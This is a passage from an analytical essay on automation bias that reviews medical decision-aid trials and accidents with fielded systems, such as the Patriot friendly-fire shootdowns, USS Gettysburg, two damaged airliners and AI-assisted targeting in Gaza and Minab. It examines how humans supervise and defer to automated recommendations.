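Another experiment found less noticeable omissions. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, gave 18 medical graduates and senior medical students the tedious job of marking every medical concept in a set of patient notes and matching it to a standard term. For some of them, the program had already marked the easier concepts. Participants could accept, change or delete these marks, and had to find the remaining concepts themselves.

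Participants with pre-filled suggestions found a median of 58% of the concepts that the program had left unmarked, while those without suggestions found a median of 74%. That comparison is weak because only three people worked without suggestions at this stage. But all participants had done a similar round without suggestions earlier, and only one of those who then received them got better at finding this type of concept. On average, the scores of those who received suggestions fell by 12%.

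The participants did not notice the decline. All of them said the suggestions had made the harder concepts easier to find, and one said they had "freed up mental bandwidth". Designers of such aids hope that people will spend the time they save on the parts a machine cannot do, but the results were close to the opposite. Participants with suggestions still found slightly more concepts overall, because they missed fewer of the easy ones. Language technology has since changed a great deal, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison is still a useful way to measure whether people search less once an aid has done part of a job.

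### Diagnosis and treatment with language models

More recent trials have given doctors large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases and earned points for their diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who had only the usual resources, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

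*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* contrasts this with a trial on managing patients, which involved complex treatment decisions. In that trial, the language model significantly improved doctors' scores. At first sight, this matches the trauma experiment, in which back-end help improved results and front-end help produced no clear gain.

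The match is probably weaker than it looks. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so one may have left more room for improvement. A chatbot can also discuss treatments during a diagnostic task and diagnoses during a treatment task, so the trials varied the question doctors had to answer more than the kind of output they saw. An average score also does not show what doctors did when the model was wrong.

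The timing of advice may matter as much here as it did in the trauma experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient and forming their first ideas. It reports signs of overreliance.

A trial of how the stage of support affects doctors' errors would give all doctors the same AI diagnosis, add a proposed treatment for half of them, and make the diagnosis wrong in some cases. It would also need cases with an important finding that the AI does not mention, so that researchers could count omissions separately. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* instead examines changes in how an AI explains a diagnosis, so every version of the output remains at the front end.

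### How far desk work resembles monitoring and command tasks

Most of these experiments resemble command tasks, because the doctor is shown a case and enters an answer on a form. In the trauma experiment, the form listed five treatments with a question about each, so participants never had to realise for themselves that a transfusion might be necessary, as a real team leader must do while also directing colleagues.

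Prescribing and marking up notes are closer to monitoring, because people have to find problems that nobody has pointed out. But the material doesn't change while they work. A student can reread a list of medicines, whereas a pilot who is slow to notice a drift in altitude may be too late to correct it. This makes the high omission rate in the prescribing experiment striking, because for most of the time students had no second task to watch. Lyell and colleagues also found that neither interruptions nor longer lists affected how often wrong alerts misled students. However, the longer lists were hardly more difficult even without alerts, so this was a weak test of whether a heavy workload makes omissions worse.

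Doctors at a desk often have better ways to check an aid than pilots do, such as ordering another test, asking a colleague or coming back to the case later. The experiments left out many of these options. Rosbach and colleagues note that their pathologists had no clinical information about the patients and no other views of the slides, so they may have deferred to the AI more often than they would at work.

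People who use decision aids at a desk usually get worse feedback than pilots do. A pilot who follows a wrong command into a stall finds out within seconds, but a pathologist who accepts a wrong percentage may never hear what happened to the patient. In the life-support experiments, people became more careful once they knew that the aid had failed. A doctor who rarely learns of an aid's mistakes has little chance to develop the same caution, even after years of use.

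## Accidents and incidents with fielded systems

When a decision aid contributes to a death in war or aviation, investigators often reconstruct what it showed, what the operators did and how much time they had. In the military cases, the failure usually began with wrong or missing information at the front end, and the response procedures then left people little chance to notice the problem.

### The Tornado

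On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot combines radars, computers and missile launchers to defend against aircraft and missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they replied to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these broad criteria as it began its descent, and a symbol on the radar screen then showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no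 reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The symbol was a front-end output because it only classified the object. But training and the rules prescribed one urgent response to it, so in practice it worked much like a recommendation to fire.

The crew had about a minute to decide and could check very little. Their encrypted IFF query was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. They could not try the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but if it had been a missile, they could have been killed.

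Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shootdowns as examples of automation bias, and say that the operators complied even though they had noticed that some displays were incorrect. Those incorrect displays were a reason for general caution, but they were not evidence that the Tornado's track was friendly. The operators who shot it down managed to make only one check, and the result agreed with the computer. If a commission error requires that contrary evidence was available in time, it is doubtful that they made one.

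The official inquiries also attributed little to individual carelessness. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the missing IFF codes, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

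The Tornado's own crew had a front-end aid that failed silently. Some power failures in the IFF equipment did not trigger a cockpit warning, and the board thought a power failure was the most likely cause. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. This looks like a miss by the aid without an omission error by the operator, because nothing in the cockpit is known to have revealed the fault.

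### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down a Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by engineering psychologist John Hawley, describes how the arrangement they chose contributed to another death. Hawley worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could track and select targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

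Later in the invasion, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, its seeker had looked for a ballistic missile, found none and picked up the aircraft instead.

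The director accepted a false front-end output but intended a cautious response. The fatal step was at the back end, where an order to prepare also served as consent to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, whereas an operator who approves a bad action with a keypress knows that the key means approval. A laboratory experiment with a clearly labelled "approve" button would not produce this error.

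The accounts differ on what the operators were looking at. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says the aircraft itself was classified as a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that a military investigation attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley believes the aircraft was in the wrong place when the interceptor began searching for a target. The difference affects what the operators could have checked. An IFF reply could have exposed the mistake if the track was the aircraft. If the track was interference, no aircraft was there to reply, and the best contrary evidence would have been that other radars detected nothing. The Defense Science Board warns that the data on these incidents are often too thin to establish exact causes.

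An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found that there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. If the board was right, the failure to stop it was an omission error with an executing aid. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Judging between these views would require a record of what the displays showed after the launch and how many seconds remained to stop the engagement.

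### Trained to trust the system

Patriot crews had good reason to trust their system against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and the other probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

When friendly sorties far outnumber enemy missiles, even a tiny rate of false alarms matters. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, yet only nine of its 11 engagements (82%) were correct. If mistaken engagements had been ten times as common, which is still only one in 2,000 sorties, 20 of 29 engagements would have been wrong. Reliability also differed by type of alert. Ten of the 11 engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real. The only one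 against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. A crew could know that Patriot was excellent against ballistic missiles and still have no evidence that its other alerts were as reliable.

In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. A revised version appeared as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). It argues that automation changes the operator's job from controlling a process to supervising it, which takes different skills. One general described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's account, the Army did roughly the opposite of what this job required after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, cutting training and putting less experienced people in the crews. Training emphasised routine drills over judgment.

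Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even when policy requires "positive human control". An aid that recommends an action and waits for approval therefore differs very little from one that executes the action alone if the crew has neither the knowledge nor the time to refuse.

Hawley's explanation deserves more weight than one written after the event, because he predicted trouble 11 years earlier. But his general warning about automatic mode does not show that better supervision would have saved the Tornado, since the crew that shot it down also lacked codes and communications. His report that similar mistakes still occur in operational tests, especially when events do not follow the script, may be better evidence, because the Army can repeat a test with other crews.

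The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, though Hawley considers their training still too short. He also accepts that people could not cope with a mass missile attack without a high degree of automation. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks waiting for permission is often too slow against ballistic missiles. Patriot units faced no more ballistic missiles during the invasion, so the restriction was never tested against them.

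### The USS Gettysburg

In a similar incident in the Red Sea in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their carrier, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. They shot down one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which came out a year later.

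Two front-end systems, IFF and Link 16 (a network that shares data between ships and aircraft), should have identified the jets. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, along with distractions among the watch team.

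This is closer to complacency than to following bad advice. The team treated the lack of a "friendly" label as informative, although the equipment that supplied the label was unreliable. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen an aid fail checked it more carefully afterwards. The Gettysburg incident suggests that seeing failures does not always have this effect, perhaps because operators can believe that somebody has fixed an intermittent fault each time it disappears.

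Within a minute or so, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire. The Navy's statement, quoted by Janes, lists causes including too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser."

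The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. The public account also does not establish whether the ship's combat system recommended the engagement, so the case is mainly evidence about front-end failures.

### Two damaged airliners

Mosier and colleagues draw on official investigations to describe two airline emergencies with almost opposite problems. In one, the aid prescribed too many actions. In the other, the crew had to work out for themselves what a warning light meant.

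In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after take-off from Singapore. Debris damaged the hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, displayed alerts for these faults and actions for the crew to take. The pilots worked through them for more than 90 minutes. ECAM often displayed the same actions again, even as a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew eventually set the list of actions aside, asked what still worked, made a plan based on that, and landed safely.

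Many of the individual alerts may have been correct, but ECAM could not determine how the faults fitted together or which actions still made sense. A study that scored single recommendations as right or wrong would not reveal this kind of back-end failure. Unlike the Patriot crew, the pilots also had time to stop following the aid and work out the situation for themselves. Their success does not show that crews should generally set prescribed actions aside, since another crew might skip the one item that matters.

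American Airlines Flight 1400, an MD-82, had an engine fire while climbing out of St Louis in September 2007. A cockpit light correctly indicated that an engine starter valve had stuck open, but the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. Moments later the fire alarm sounded, apparently surprising the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to cause a fire.

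The aid did flag the problem, so this was not strictly an omission error. The light showed a fact without its significance, and the recommended response was in a handbook that the crew had to think of opening. A message that named the danger and the first action might have helped, but it might not have prevented the fire, because so little time passed before the alarm. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the later hydraulic and electrical failures partly on the crew's delay in completing the fire checklist, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine. The pilots had interrupted the checklist for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were going back, which suggests that even a good recommendation is of limited use if nothing helps the crew to put it first.

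### Target lists in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military system that processes large amounts of data about people in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that it produced lists of potential targets, and that analysts often approved the targets with little scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

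Lavender is a front-end aid if the military's description is right, and a recommending aid if Abraham's is, because in his account a name on the list is a proposal to attack. The two accounts conflict about what analysts did. A rule requiring independent examination does not settle this, because commanders can keep such a rule on paper while setting a pace that makes it impossible to follow.

Some commentators have called the reported approvals automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts could not reasonably have had time to verify a target or act on contrary information, the resulting deaths were due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system rather than automation bias. The disagreement is partly about responsibility, since "bias" implies a lapse by the analyst when the fault may lie with whoever decided that a few seconds were enough to verify a target.

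The argument seems right about analysts who had no choice, but an analyst who could have taken longer and saw no need to would still be a good example of automation bias. The commanders who set the pace might be another, if they had weeks to test the system's accuracy and assumed it was good. A lack of time also doesn't establish malice, which depends on what those commanders knew and intended. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming at them, whereas an army working through a list of targets can often choose to go more slowly.

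### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In *Pentagon Report*, Turse (2026) attributes the strike to a US "targeting error". The Pentagon had not published its full inquiry by late October, and the role of AI remained unresolved.

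Most of what is publicly known comes from officials speaking to reporters. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, the US military's Maven system recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Maven could still have played a large role, because a person who follows a wrong recommendation also makes the final decision.

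If these reports are right, an error in old front-end data passed into a back-end recommendation. Whether the person who approved it made a commission error depends on what evidence they could have seen. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Pentagon had a warning about the data before the strike and that no one acted on an analyst's remark. On that account, the Pentagon had contrary evidence, but if it was in another office's files and the approver had no way of finding it, the fault lies with how the organisation handles warnings.

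Central Command has since tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could help if they use newer or different information, but if they rely on the same old images, they will tend to repeat the mistake and make it look confirmed.

### Why accidents are hard to learn from

Accidents have no comparison group like the unaided pilots in the icing experiment. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the Patriot crews would have shot down with a plain radar screen, or how many ballistic missiles they would have missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm in Somalia over time. Harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting, and the paper finds no evidence that AI reduced it. This counts against confident claims of a benefit, but a comparison over time cannot separate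 the effect of AI from other changes in the campaign, such as its choice of targets or its rules for strikes.

Operators' successes also leave few records. The Patriot figures include every known engagement but not the false tracks that crews noticed and ignored. If there were two false tracks, crews acted on both, and if there were 200, they caught 99%. These two possibilities would call for very different remedies. Hawley mentions several near misses from the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. Mosier and colleagues chose the airline cases to illustrate why cockpit aids need to take context into account, so those cases are a selection too.

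People who know how an accident ended tend to think the decisive clue was obvious, and may settle on a cause before anyone has established it. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) drew a lesson about AI from the loss of three American F-15s days after it happened, when it was still unclear whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

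Even a complete record would not separate the effects of the front end and the back end in most of these cases, because the systems automated several stages at once. The Tornado's loss involved a wrong classification, an alarming symbol, a rule that permitted firing and a crew trained to fire early. Removing any one of these might have saved the aircraft, so assigning each a share of the accident makes little sense. The Army could learn more by replaying the same track to many crews in a simulator, showing some only the radar data, some the missile symbol and others an explicit recommendation to fire. It would also need to include tracks of real missiles, so that a crew could not do well by never firing.
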